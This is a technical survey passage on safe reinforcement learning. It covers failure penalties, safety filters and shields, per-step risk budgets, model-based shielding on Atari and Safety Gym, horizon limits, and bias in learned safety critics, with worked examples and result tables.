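Geibel and Wysotzki rejected a large penalty for failure because it does not let an engineer choose a level of risk. This objection no longer applies if the acceptable level is zero. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system, some finite penalty is high enough to make every optimal policy safe when started from any state in the viability kernel. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can, even if the penalty is raised further. The agent then needs no separate risk estimate, because one value function accounts for both reward and safety.

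The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. Failure is inevitable from any state outside it, so raising the penalty $p$ can make the value of those states arbitrarily low. An agent inside the kernel can avoid the penalty altogether, so the value there cannot fall below that of the best safe policy. Once $p$ is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore never worthwhile.

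The argument only works if the time between leaving the kernel and failing has an upper limit, $T_f$. Discounting multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^{T_f}$, so a later failure requires a higher penalty. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that gets a reward of −1 per unit of time while moving to the far end and 1 per unit of time while falling off. With the settings used in their plots, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 295 if it takes 5. An engineer can avoid such large penalties by penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, in this case crossing the edge of the shelf.

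The required penalty also depends on the reward. In a simulated satellite task, a penalty of 1 was enough when the agent earned a reward only for reaching and staying in the desired orbit. When it earned one for being near the right height at any speed, states from which it was bound to fail could also look attractive, and the penalty had to be 111.

With no task reward, any positive penalty for failure works, and the optimal value is negative exactly where failure is inevitable. An engineer can therefore find the viability kernel with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

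Massiani and colleagues show that the result does not extend to risk limits above zero. With such a limit, the right penalty makes a safe and an unsafe action equally attractive, as a penalty of about 101 does at the cliff edge, so some optimal policies exceed the limit. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the value function. The theorem describes the policy at the end of learning, so the agent may still fail many times while it learns.

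### Safety filters that cost no reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter can protect the agent during learning without limiting what it can achieve in the long run, if the filter is sufficiently permissive. Many researchers expect filters to impose such a limit. The theorem concerns a perfect filter for the maximum feasible region, which never lets through an action that might take the agent out of the region and never changes any other action.

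They treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, the filter passes or replaces it, and the learner observes the result. Under this arrangement, they prove that:

- the agent stays in the maximum feasible region throughout training, whatever it proposes;
- a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, if its usual conditions hold there;
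- a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when it acts through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The third claim follows from comparing two Bellman equations, one that maximizes value over all safe actions and one that maximizes it over all proposals after filtering. The filter maps every proposal to a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both equations maximize over the same actions and have the same solution.

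The filter has to stay in place after training because the learner never experiences the consequences of its unsafe proposals and so doesn't learn to stop making them. SAILR instead penalises interventions so that the finished policy can run without its filter.

This theorem is consistent with the result of Heck and colleagues, who prove that no shield can both hold every policy to a risk limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Their result is about limits on a probability, where caution in one branch allows more risk in another. If the limit is zero, any action that might take the agent out of the region breaks it, however careful the agent is elsewhere, so the filter can judge each action separately.

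The theorem depends on demanding assumptions: a perfect filter exists, the agent starts inside the region, and neither the environment nor the filter changes. It does not apply at the cliff edge, for example, because the edge is outside the region. It also compares the filtered agent only with policies that never fail, and an agent that accepts some risk may earn more reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive fast around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. Both used a safety value and a fallback policy that neural networks had learned in advance. The first compared the safety value with a cut-off. The second, like Model Predictive Shielding, simulated the proposed action and then the fallback. It accepted the action if, within 100 steps, the car came almost to a stop without a collision.

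The agent with the simulating filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. The agent with the learned-value filter had some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered learners, one of which was Constrained Policy Optimization. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most, possibly because it wasted no time on episodes that ended at a wall.

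The two filters support different parts of the theorem. The filter that had no violations accepts only states from which its own fallback can recover, so it may be stricter than a perfect filter. The other approximates the maximum feasible region more directly, but it made errors, and the researchers chose its cut-off from several by comparing the resulting reward and violations. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The safety policy had already trained for two million steps in a simulator where collisions do no harm.

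Oh and colleagues mention earlier filters with neural safety values for walking robots, robot arms, air traffic and car racing, some by members of the same team. They also cite a 2025 paper by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy that applies reachability analysis in a latent space, the compressed description of a situation that a neural network learns from raw observations. This could extend the approach to dangers that are hard to express as a distance to an obstacle. But a filter built on a learned model can at best find the maximum feasible region of that model. If the model does not represent some type of failure, the filter will treat the states that lead to that failure as safe.

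## Whether the future the estimate assumes is the one that follows

Best-case risk is the right estimate if the agent takes one action and then behaves as safely as it can until the risk horizon ends, and if nothing after the horizon matters. An agent that pursues reward usually does not behave that safely, and its surroundings can still harm it after the horizon. A filter that accepts no risk and has an unlimited horizon does not depend on either assumption.

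### Why zero risk carries over to the next step

Suppose a filter in a finite system passes an action only if the action's best-case risk over an unlimited horizon is exactly zero. If the filter's model is right and the starting state has a best-case risk of zero, so that a safe continuation exists, then induction over the steps proves that the agent never enters an unsafe state.

At the start, the best-case risk of the agent's state is zero by assumption. Suppose it is still zero after $t$ steps. The risk of a state is the minimum over its actions, so at least one action has zero risk, and the filter has something to pass. Whichever action $a$ it passes in the current state $s$ satisfies

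$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{\min}(s')=0.$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so every state the action might lead to also has a best-case risk of zero. The agent is in one of these states after $t+1$ steps, which completes the induction. Unsafe states have a risk of 1, so the agent is never in one.

The proof requires only that the safest actions remain available. It still holds if the agent takes the riskiest action the filter allows at every step, which is why the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues protects any learner. Such a filter needs to know only which next states are possible, not how likely they are.

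### How a positive threshold lets risk build up

With a threshold $\delta$ above zero, the sum only has to be at most $\delta$, and the induction fails in two places. First, a small sum can include a next state with a high risk. For example, an action that leads with probability 0.04 to a state where failure is certain, and otherwise to a safe state, passes a threshold of 0.05. Second, even if the next state is acceptable, the filter compares the next action's risk with the full threshold, although the agent has already used some of the risk it was allowed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deliberately ignores past risk in this way because a shield without memory is easier to compute.

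At the cliff edge, the best-case risk of staying is 0.0199 at every visit, because the estimate assumes that the agent leaves at the next step. The estimate is correct for an agent that does leave then. But it is always below the 5% threshold, so the agent is allowed to stay every time. An agent that does so has fallen with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$ after 100 steps and about 99% after 500.

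The same reasoning gives a general limit. An unsafe next state adds its full probability to the sum, so the chance that an action fails immediately is never higher than its best-case risk. If the model is right and the filter always finds an action that passes, the agent survives each step with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever happened before. Multiplying these probabilities gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure within }T\text{ steps})\le 1-(1-\delta)^{T}.$$

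For a 5% threshold, the bound is 40% after 10 steps and 99.4% after 100. The agent at the cliff edge stays below it because only about half of the 0.0199 is immediate risk. No smaller bound holds in general, because if leaving carried no risk and each stay carried a 5% chance of a fall, an agent that always stayed would fail with exactly the probability the bound gives.

### Making the limit hold for a whole run

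Lowering the threshold is the simplest response, and it reduced failures in the bridge experiment of Mitta and colleagues. To keep the failure probability over $T$ steps within a limit $L$, the threshold must satisfy $\delta\le1-(1-L)^{1/T}$ under the bound. For a limit of 5%, this is 0.051% over 100 steps and 0.0005% over 10,000. The calculation assumes that the agent takes the full permitted risk at every step, so the threshold forbids a larger risk at one step even if the agent is careful afterwards.

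Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give each step its own threshold. Their agent has a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that learns to minimise the probability of ever failing. At step $t$, the task policy's action goes ahead if its fallback risk under the backup policy is below $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The thresholds may add up to no more than the overall limit $\epsilon$. For a run of $T$ steps, each can be $\epsilon/T$. For an endless run, one choice is

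$$\epsilon_t=\frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2},$$

which adds up to exactly $\epsilon$.

They find that equal shares are typically too cautious, and they also describe a running budget. They update this budget using only each action's immediate risk, as a constrained planner updates its remaining allowance, because subtracting the action's whole risk would count future risk twice. The table applies each rule to the cliff edge, with a 5% limit and a backup policy that leaves the edge.

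| Rule | Thresholds at successive visits | Stays before leaving | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 5% threshold every time | 5%, 5%, 5%, … | No limit | 100% |
| Equal shares over 100 steps | 0.05%, 0.05%, … | 0 | 1.0% |
| Shrinking series | 3.04%, 0.76%, … | 1 | 2.0% |
| Budget minus the whole risk of each action | 5%, 3.01%, 1.02% | 2 | 3.0% |
| Budget minus the immediate risk | 5%, 4.04%, 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% | 4 | 4.9% |

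The last two rows differ because of double counting. The 1.99% risk of a stay includes the risk of leaving afterwards, so subtracting all of it counts a departure at every visit, although the agent departs only once.

Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ if the thresholds add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below $\epsilon$. These conditions appear to be too weak. Failures in which the task policy last acted at step $t$ have probability at most $\epsilon_t$, and these bounds add up to at most $\epsilon$. But a run can also fail without the task policy ever acting, with probability as high as the backup policy's risk from the start, so the total can come close to $2\epsilon$.

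Suppose every first move carries a 4.9% chance of failure and otherwise leads to safe ground, where the task policy can earn a reward by taking a 0.49% risk at each of nine further steps. With a 5% limit and equal thresholds of 0.5%, the backup policy makes the first move and the filter passes all nine risky actions, so the total risk is about 9%. A designer can keep the total within the limit $\epsilon$ by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing the rest.

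The running budget has a similar weakness when an action can lead to several states. If an action leads to a state where failure is inevitable with probability 0.04, and otherwise to a safe state, its immediate risk is zero. The agent therefore reaches the safe state with its 5% budget intact, and the total risk can reach $0.04+0.96\times0.05=8.8\%$. The ProbShield method avoids this by dividing the budget among the possible next states, but this gives the agent many more choices to learn about.

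Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG and ProbShield on four small tasks with known probabilities. RECREG earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid world. Its measured safety was 95.1% on a task that required 96%, and ProbShield's was 98.5% on one that required 99%. Both shortfalls are about as large as the reported error margins.

Any budget also depends on an assumption about the branches a run did not take. Heck and colleagues measure the agent's "incurred risk", which is how much more dangerously it has acted than the safest policy would have. The allowance is the limit minus the safest policy's risk. At the cliff edge this is four percentage points, enough for four stays at just under one point each. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts safely in all other branches, and intervenes only when the present run alone would break the limit. Their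 pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches and overrides the agent until it has been cautious enough. In the earlier example with two branches and a limit of 0.5, the optimistic shield permits the dangerous action in both branches, while the pessimistic shield permits it in neither.

### Simulating the policy that will run

A budget-based method still assumes that the agent retreats after each action, and counts it against the budget when the agent does not. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces this assumption with a simulation of what the agent's task policy would do next.

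The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the game or robot will respond to actions. It also learns a task policy that maximises reward, a backup policy that minimises safety costs, and two safety critics that predict the task policy's future costs. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield simulates it in the world model and lets the task policy continue for 15 steps. The critics then estimate the cost beyond that point. This extends the horizon to 30 steps while avoiding the model errors that would accumulate in a longer simulation. The shield repeats this 512 times and allows the action if enough runs are safe. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

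This estimate detects the danger at the cliff edge that best-case risk misses. If the task policy always stays, its risk over 30 steps is $1-0.99^{30}\approx26\%$, so a 5% threshold rejects the first stay. The estimate also avoids the circular dependence, because the task policy learns from reward and does not use the estimate. But the simulation leaves out the shield. In reality, the backup policy would interrupt the task policy before many of the simulated failures, so the shield may intervene long before it is necessary.

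Simulation also does not stop risk from building up. Suppose the task policy always has a 1% chance of a violation in the next 30 steps, and the shield accepts this. Over 3,000 steps, the chance of a violation is again $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$. Reaching that level takes 30 times as long as it does for the agent that stays at the cliff edge.

Goodall and Belardinelli wanted each 30-step future to be safe with probability at least 90%, and allowed for an estimation error of 0.09. The shield therefore required 99% of the simulated runs to be safe, which means at most 5 failures in 512. They prove that with a learned model the estimate is within an error $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with confidence $1-\eta$, if the number of simulated runs is at least

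$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

With 512 runs and $\varepsilon=0.09$, this guarantees only about 75% confidence for each check. The theorem also requires the model's transition probabilities to be within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon/30=0.003$ from the true ones in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption strong and suggest it may have to hold only in states that matter for safety.

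The experiments tested the method on five Atari games for ten million steps each, with rules such as not overheating a gun or running out of oxygen. All three agents in the table use the DreamerV3 learning algorithm. One has no safety mechanism, one has an adjustable penalty for violations, and one has the shield.

| Game | Violations: no safety mechanism | Violations: penalty | Violations: shield | Best score: no safety mechanism | Best score: shield |
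|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with no safety mechanism, but more than 10,000 remained in every game. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. On Enduro, two learners without any safety mechanism or world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The high scores partly reflect the choice of games, since an agent that avoids being hit in Seaquest also plays longer and scores more.

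Reward and safety conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that the original method gave very uneven results there. They suspect that the two policies compete for control: the task policy heads for the goal through an unsafe area, the backup policy brakes, and the task policy then proposes the same route again. The shield prevents the simulated future each time, but the agent never takes the safe detour either.

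Oh and colleagues mention similar reports of "chattering" from control engineering. In their setup, the learner experiences the results of the filter's corrections and can adapt to them. The task policy in approximate model-based shielding instead trains inside the world model without corrections, which probably makes the conflict worse.

The remedy was to give the task policy information about safety. In the simplest version, training subtracts a multiple of the predicted safety cost from the reward. The table compares results for this version and for an agent with an adaptive penalty but no shield, averaged over five training runs.

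| Task | Violations: shield and penalty | Violations: adaptive penalty only | Return: shield and penalty | Return: adaptive penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded agents had between 43% and 63% fewer violations and earned less reward. In a run ten times as long on the first task, the simplest version appeared to become unstable. Two other versions remained stable, one that reduces the influence of actions the backup policy classifies as critical and one that reduces the influence of simulated runs that end in a violation.

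In *RECREG*, the same researchers stopped simulating the task policy. The version for complex tasks simulates the proposed action and then the backup policy. On Seaquest, it collected more reward than approximate model-based shielding in five training runs, with a low violation rate. They criticise Recovery RL for a related reason: its critic measures the risk of the task and recovery policies in combination, so it can reject actions from which the recovery policy alone could have saved the agent. A more realistic forecast of the agent's behaviour is therefore not always a better test. If a reliable backup policy will take over in time, whether it can still succeed matters more than what the task policy would have done.

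### Dangers beyond the horizon

Even a correct forecast of the agent's behaviour can leave out a danger that comes after the forecast's last step. For example, a car drives along a row of cells that ends at a wall. At each step, it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. It is travelling at speed 3 with two free cells between it and the wall.

The hardest braking reduces the speed to 2, so the car moves two cells and ends the step short of the wall. Its best-case risk over one step is therefore 0. At the next step, the car can slow down only to speed 1, so it moves one more cell and hits the wall. Its best-case risk over two steps is therefore 1.

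A car braking as hard as it can from speed $v$ travels $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stops, which is three cells at speed 3. A filter that checks only one step ahead can let the car reach a state where a crash is unavoidable. At speed 3 with five free cells ahead, it lets the car keep its speed, which leaves two free cells, too few to stop in. Slowing to speed 2 would have left three free cells, more than enough to stop.

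The induction fails here even with a zero threshold and an exact model. If an action has zero risk over $m$ steps, the next state has zero risk over the remaining $m-1$ steps. But the next check covers $m$ steps, and the previous check did not include the last one. For the same reason, eventually no action passes a filter with a short horizon, so the bound on accumulated risk also fails.

A long enough horizon solves the problem for the car. If its top speed is $v$, a filter that looks $v$ steps ahead detects every unavoidable crash. Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* assumes that such a horizon exists, so that any action whose eventual risk reaches the threshold already reaches it within some fixed number of steps. Its examples are a car that can no longer stop in time and a submarine that runs out of oxygen. When engineers do not know how many steps are needed, *RECREG* suggests increasing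 the horizon until the agent is as safe as required, which in practice means finding out from failures that the horizon was too short.

But too long a horizon can make every action look equally bad, which is partly why Jansen and colleagues limited theirs.

### Requiring a plan to end somewhere safe

Predictive safety filters keep the short horizon but add a condition on its last step. The agent must have a plan that avoids unsafe states and ends in a terminal safe set, made up of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the car, this set could be all the cells before the wall at speed 0, with a controller that does nothing.

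The condition restores the induction, so once the filter has a verified plan, a safe continuation always exists. The filter permits a proposed action only if it can find a new verified plan that starts with that action. Otherwise, the agent takes the next step of the old plan, and the terminal controller takes over when that plan ends. The recoverable set of a fallback policy has the same structure, except that a predictive filter can search for a new plan at each step.

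With this condition, a horizon that is too short makes the filter reject safe actions instead of allowing unsafe ones. Suppose the car must be able to stop within two steps after each action. Stopping from speed 3 takes three steps, so the filter forbids speed 3 even on an empty road.

*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) covers systems with disturbances, such as wind or model errors, that stay within known limits. The terminal controller must keep the system safe under every such disturbance. The system may leave the terminal set as long as it never violates the constraint, which is less strict than the usual requirement that it stay in the set. Engineers can often find a terminal set by approximating the system near a resting point with linear equations.

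The difficult part is finding plans quickly, since searching for them directly means solving a hard optimisation problem at every step. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to reach the terminal set safely while a second network chooses the worst disturbances. Let $h(x)$ be positive where state $x$ violates the constraint, and let $l(x)$ be zero or negative exactly in the terminal set. The value of a run up to time $T$ is

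$$\min_{\tau\le T}\ \max\Big\{\,l(x_\tau),\ \max_{k\le\tau}h(x_k)\Big\}.$$

The value is zero or negative if the system reaches the terminal set at some time $\tau$ without violating a constraint first. For the car, let $l$ be its speed and $h$ the number of cells by which it overshoots the last free cell. From speed 3, braking as hard as possible gives a value of 1 with two free cells, so that state fails, and a value of 0 with three, so that state passes.

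The filter uses the network to propose a path but does not rely on the network's own estimate of this value. It calculates how far disturbances could push the system off that path, and permits the action only if every possible path is safe. A poorly trained network should therefore make the filter stricter rather than less safe. Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on a single numerical example, and it requires known limits on the disturbances and a terminal set found in advance.

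### Looking a few steps ahead in Atari games

Researchers can study the horizon on its own in Atari games, because a computer can run an exact copy of the game. The games are deterministic apart from the random conditions that researchers add, so a small risk does not build up from step to step.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and checked existing agents against them from 30 starting positions per game. All the agents broke the same 24 rules, and only 4 rules held for every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but even the best broke more than half of the rules.

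Their "bounded-prescience shield" tries out future actions in the copy of the game. It permits an action if at least one sequence of later actions avoids a violation up to the horizon, which again makes the best-case assumption. It then takes the permitted action that the agent rates highest. If every sequence leads to a violation, the agent does what it would have done without the shield. To save time, the shield first checks whether the agent's own choices are safe and searches for alternatives only if they are not.

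Giacobbe and colleagues call a rule "shallow" if the agent could always have prevented a violation by acting differently in the last ten frames before it. The rule against overheating the gun in Assault is shallow because the agent only has to stop firing just before the gun overheats. In tests of two agents, the shield with a five-step horizon eliminated all violations of the shallow rules without further training.

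The shield could not enforce many of the other rules. One agent broke 26 of the 43 rules from every starting position, with and without the shield, and the other broke 21. In Bowling, one rule forbids missing all the pins. The player makes the mistake when throwing the ball, hundreds of frames before the miss, and by the time the shield can detect the coming miss, no action can prevent it.

A much longer search is impractical. An Atari controller has up to 18 actions, so five steps can produce $18^5$ sequences, almost 1.9 million, and each further step multiplies the number by 18. The shield has to check far fewer in most situations, but the computation still grows exponentially with the horizon. Approximate model-based shielding reaches 30 steps because it simulates only the task policy's choices instead of searching through alternatives. But it relies on a learned model and assumes that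 the agent will keep following the task policy.

### Discounting as a soft horizon

Many safety critics have no fixed horizon and discount future risk instead. Multiplying the risk by $\gamma$ at each step is equivalent to assuming that the run ends harmlessly with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. A failure that would otherwise be certain in $n$ steps then counts as a risk of $\gamma^n$, the probability that the run lasts long enough for it to happen. At $\gamma=0.99$, the assumed run lasts 100 steps on average.

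A failure that is certain to happen still passes a risk threshold $\delta$ if it is at least $\ln\delta/\ln\gamma$ steps away, because discounting by $\gamma$ per step reduces its estimated risk to $\delta$ or less. For a 5% threshold, this distance is 14 steps at $\gamma=0.8$, 29 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 299 at $\gamma=0.99$. At any of these values, a critic would detect the braking car's crash two steps ahead, which a check that looks only one step ahead misses.

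Discounting also reduces the weight of risks well within this distance. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 6% chance of failure 20 steps away counts as $0.06\times0.99^{20}\approx4.9\%$, which falls below a 5% threshold, so the action is allowed. An undiscounted estimate over a 20-step horizon would count the full 6% and block the action.

Approximate model-based shielding uses discounting to tell when a violation happens. If a violation costs $C$, one at step $t$ of a simulated run has a discounted cost of $\gamma^{t-1}C$. The shield treats a run as safe if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, so a single violation makes the run unsafe if and only if it happens within the first $T$ steps. This test works for violations that occur in the simulation, but the critics, which extend the horizon from 15 to 30 steps, predict an average cost. If we take $\gamma=0.99$ for illustration, the cut-off for 30 steps is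 about $0.75\,C$, so a run that ends with a 70% chance of an imminent violation still counts as safe.

*RECREG* trains its backup policy with "eventual discounting", which penalizes a violation equally no matter when it happens. This removes the soft horizon from the backup policy's objective, but the check on each action still uses a finite horizon when the agent does not know the transition probabilities.

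## Learning the estimate from the data a cautious policy collects

A risk estimate has a definite meaning once it assumes that the agent will later follow a fixed fallback policy or take the safest actions. But unless an engineer supplies an exact model, the agent has to learn the estimate from experience, so a second loop remains. The estimate shapes the policy, the policy determines which data the agent collects, and the data shape the next estimate.

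An agent that overestimates an action's risk may never try the action and so never discover the error, like the agent whose uninformative prior locked it into one action. If an agent underestimates the risk, it keeps taking the action and corrects its estimate from the failures that follow.

### Fewer failures, worse estimates

A safety critic gets its direct evidence of danger from unsafe states, which a safe policy rarely enters. As the policy becomes safer, it collects fewer violations, so the critic's risk estimate gets worse and the policy that relies on it becomes less safe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this problem, because a policy that earns more reward also collects more examples of how to earn it.

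Their analysis uses the safety function from feasible policy iteration, $F=\gamma^{N}$, averaged over runs, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. Suppose the agent estimates $F$ for a state from $K$ complete runs that start there, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $N$. The expected relative error is then at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} .$$

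The bound grows if violations take longer to happen or if their timing varies more. Unlike the error of an average, the second term does not shrink as $K$ increases. The theorem covers only states from which the policy fails after a finite number of steps on average. From a state that the policy keeps safe, every run gives a value of exactly 0, so the estimate has no error.

Yang and colleagues call one policy safer than another if it is less likely to move closer to a violation at each step. The safer policy takes longer to fail, and they prove, under several assumptions, that its time to failure varies at least as much as the other policy's. They assume that the distance to a violation can change only by a limited amount per step and that, far from a violation, the time the agent needs for the first stretch is only weakly correlated with the time it needs for the rest. They also assume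 that both policies move closer to a violation at least half the time, which excludes any policy that usually backs away from danger. The proof also has a gap, because it changes the policy in one state at a time and treats the variance in all other states as unchanged, although runs from those states may pass through the changed one.

A growing bound does not have to mean a growing error. Yang and colleagues illustrate their result with an agent that moves randomly along a line, and the same example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the agent starts ten steps from an edge and moves one step towards it or away from it each time. The table, calculated here, assumes 100 complete runs and $\gamma=0.97$, the discount factor for safety in their experiments. (It uses a variance proportional to the distance from the edge. Their formula has the square of the distance, which is a mistake,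 but the variance still grows as the agent becomes safer.)

| Chance of a step towards the edge | Average steps until a fall | True value of $F$ | Bound on the relative error | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.51 | 500 | 0.10 | about 5 billion | 0.16 |

The relative error grows far more slowly than the bound. The absolute error rises from 0.005 to 0.019, then falls to 0.016 because $F$ becomes small. The absolute error matters here because the learner classifies states by comparing the estimate with a fixed cut-off.

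The theorem understates the problem in one respect, because it holds the number of complete runs constant, but a learner usually has a fixed number of steps. In the same number of steps, the agent in the first row completes four times as many runs as the agent in the second row.

### Failing on purpose

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose training a second policy to violate the constraint as soon as possible. In their method, feasible dual policy iteration, the main policy still learns to earn reward and stay safe. When the critic classifies more than 95% of recent states as safe, the second policy collects half of the data, and the total amount of data stays the same.

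The second policy's data would make the main policy look reckless, so the learner corrects them by importance sampling. It multiplies the training error of each recorded step by a weight that compares how likely the two policies were to produce that step:

$$w_t=\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{second}}(a_k\mid s_k)} .$$

If the second policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and the main policy takes it with probability 0.05, the weight falls to a tenth. After five such actions the weight is 0.00001, and the data contribute almost nothing. The learner therefore also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in both directions. The weights are approximate because many paths can lead to the same state, and the formula uses only the one the agent took.

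Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated navigation and locomotion tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five training runs of two million steps each. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task without the second policy, and adding it made them about ten times as common on most tasks. The researchers measured the critic's errors on four tasks and found them more tightly concentrated around zero with the second policy. This is more direct evidence for the paradox than the theorems provide.

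Averaged over all tasks, the method had the lowest cost and nearly the highest reward of the nine algorithms compared. The table shows some of the results from the last tenth of training. Cost is the average number of violating steps per episode, given with its standard deviation over runs.

| Task | Cost without second policy | Cost with second policy | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
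| Reaching a goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Pushing a box | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| One-legged hopper | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

The improvement is clear for reaching a goal, but results on the other three tasks vary widely between runs. On the box task, a standard algorithm with a fixed penalty for violations had a slightly lower cost of 0.38. More deliberate failure can also raise the cost. When the researchers doubled the permitted difference between the two policies, the average cost over eight tasks rose to about twenty times as much.

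These costs must come from the main policy alone, because the second policy violates constraints on purpose. On a real robot, its violations would cause the damage that safe exploration is meant to prevent. Yang and colleagues therefore intend the method for training in a simulator and aim for a safe final policy rather than safety during training. They suggest combining it with methods that allow violations only inside a learned model, but that model would have to correctly predict failures that the real agent has never experienced.

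### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Noise in risk estimates also biases them downwards when an agent looks for the safest action. Suppose an agent has three actions, each with a true risk of 10%. Each estimate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, independently of the others, so it is right on average. The lowest estimate is 15% only if all three are too high, which has a probability of 1/8. On average it is therefore

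$$\tfrac78\times0.05+\tfrac18\times0.15=0.0625,$$

although no action has a risk below 10%. With ten actions, the average is almost exactly 5%.

The error grows as the learner uses the estimate to compute risks in earlier states. Suppose three actions in an earlier state all lead to this one, and the learner estimates their risks from the lowest estimate above, with new errors of plus or minus five percentage points. The lowest of the three new estimates is 2.5% on average, a quarter of the true risk.

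Best-case risk takes such a minimum at every step, but critics that estimate the current policy's cost have a similar bias. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that a learner over its cost limit changes its policy to lower the predicted cost, so it drifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. They compared the predictions of two learners, one of them Constrained Policy Optimization, with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both learners consistently and significantly underestimated the cost during training.

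*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe cost underestimation in a learner that reuses data from older policies, a setting where errors tend to be larger. Its method trains several critics independently and replaces the single estimate with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true cost is unlikely to exceed. This bound is commonly the critics' average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. In the example with three actions, adding one standard deviation, or five percentage points, turns the possible estimates into 10% and 20%. The lowest of the three estimates then averages 11.25% and is never below the true risk.

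The margin also changes which action looks safest. An agent that compares only mean estimates prefers an action with an estimated risk of 8% and a standard deviation of five percentage points to one with an estimated risk of 10% and a standard deviation of one point. If it adds one standard deviation to each mean, the values become 13% and 11%, and it prefers the second action, whose risk it knows more precisely. Risk-aware Cautious RL instead selects the safest later actions by their mean risk and adds its margin afterwards, so the margin must also offset the downward bias.

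*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which applies confidence bounds to learning from a fixed set of recorded data, notes that the bounds narrow the set of policies that count as safe. The bounds can also fail if all the critics have learned from the same data and make the same mistake, because the critics then disagree little.

Gao and colleagues instead add a cost to states that resemble recently visited unsafe ones. This raises the estimate mainly where the agent has already encountered danger, and they report far fewer violations with comparable reward. However, the memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy. It should hold fewer of them as the policy becomes safer, so the safety paradox may affect this method too. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute violations to both biased estimates and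 exploration that ignores cost, so they combine a conservative cost estimate with a limit on the cost of exploration.

### Growing a safe zone without a violation

Wide confidence bounds keep an agent away from the places it knows least about, so an agent that must never fail needs a way to learn about them without going there. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives a method for deterministic systems. The agent knows in advance which states are unsafe and only has to learn where its actions lead, so it does not need examples of failure.

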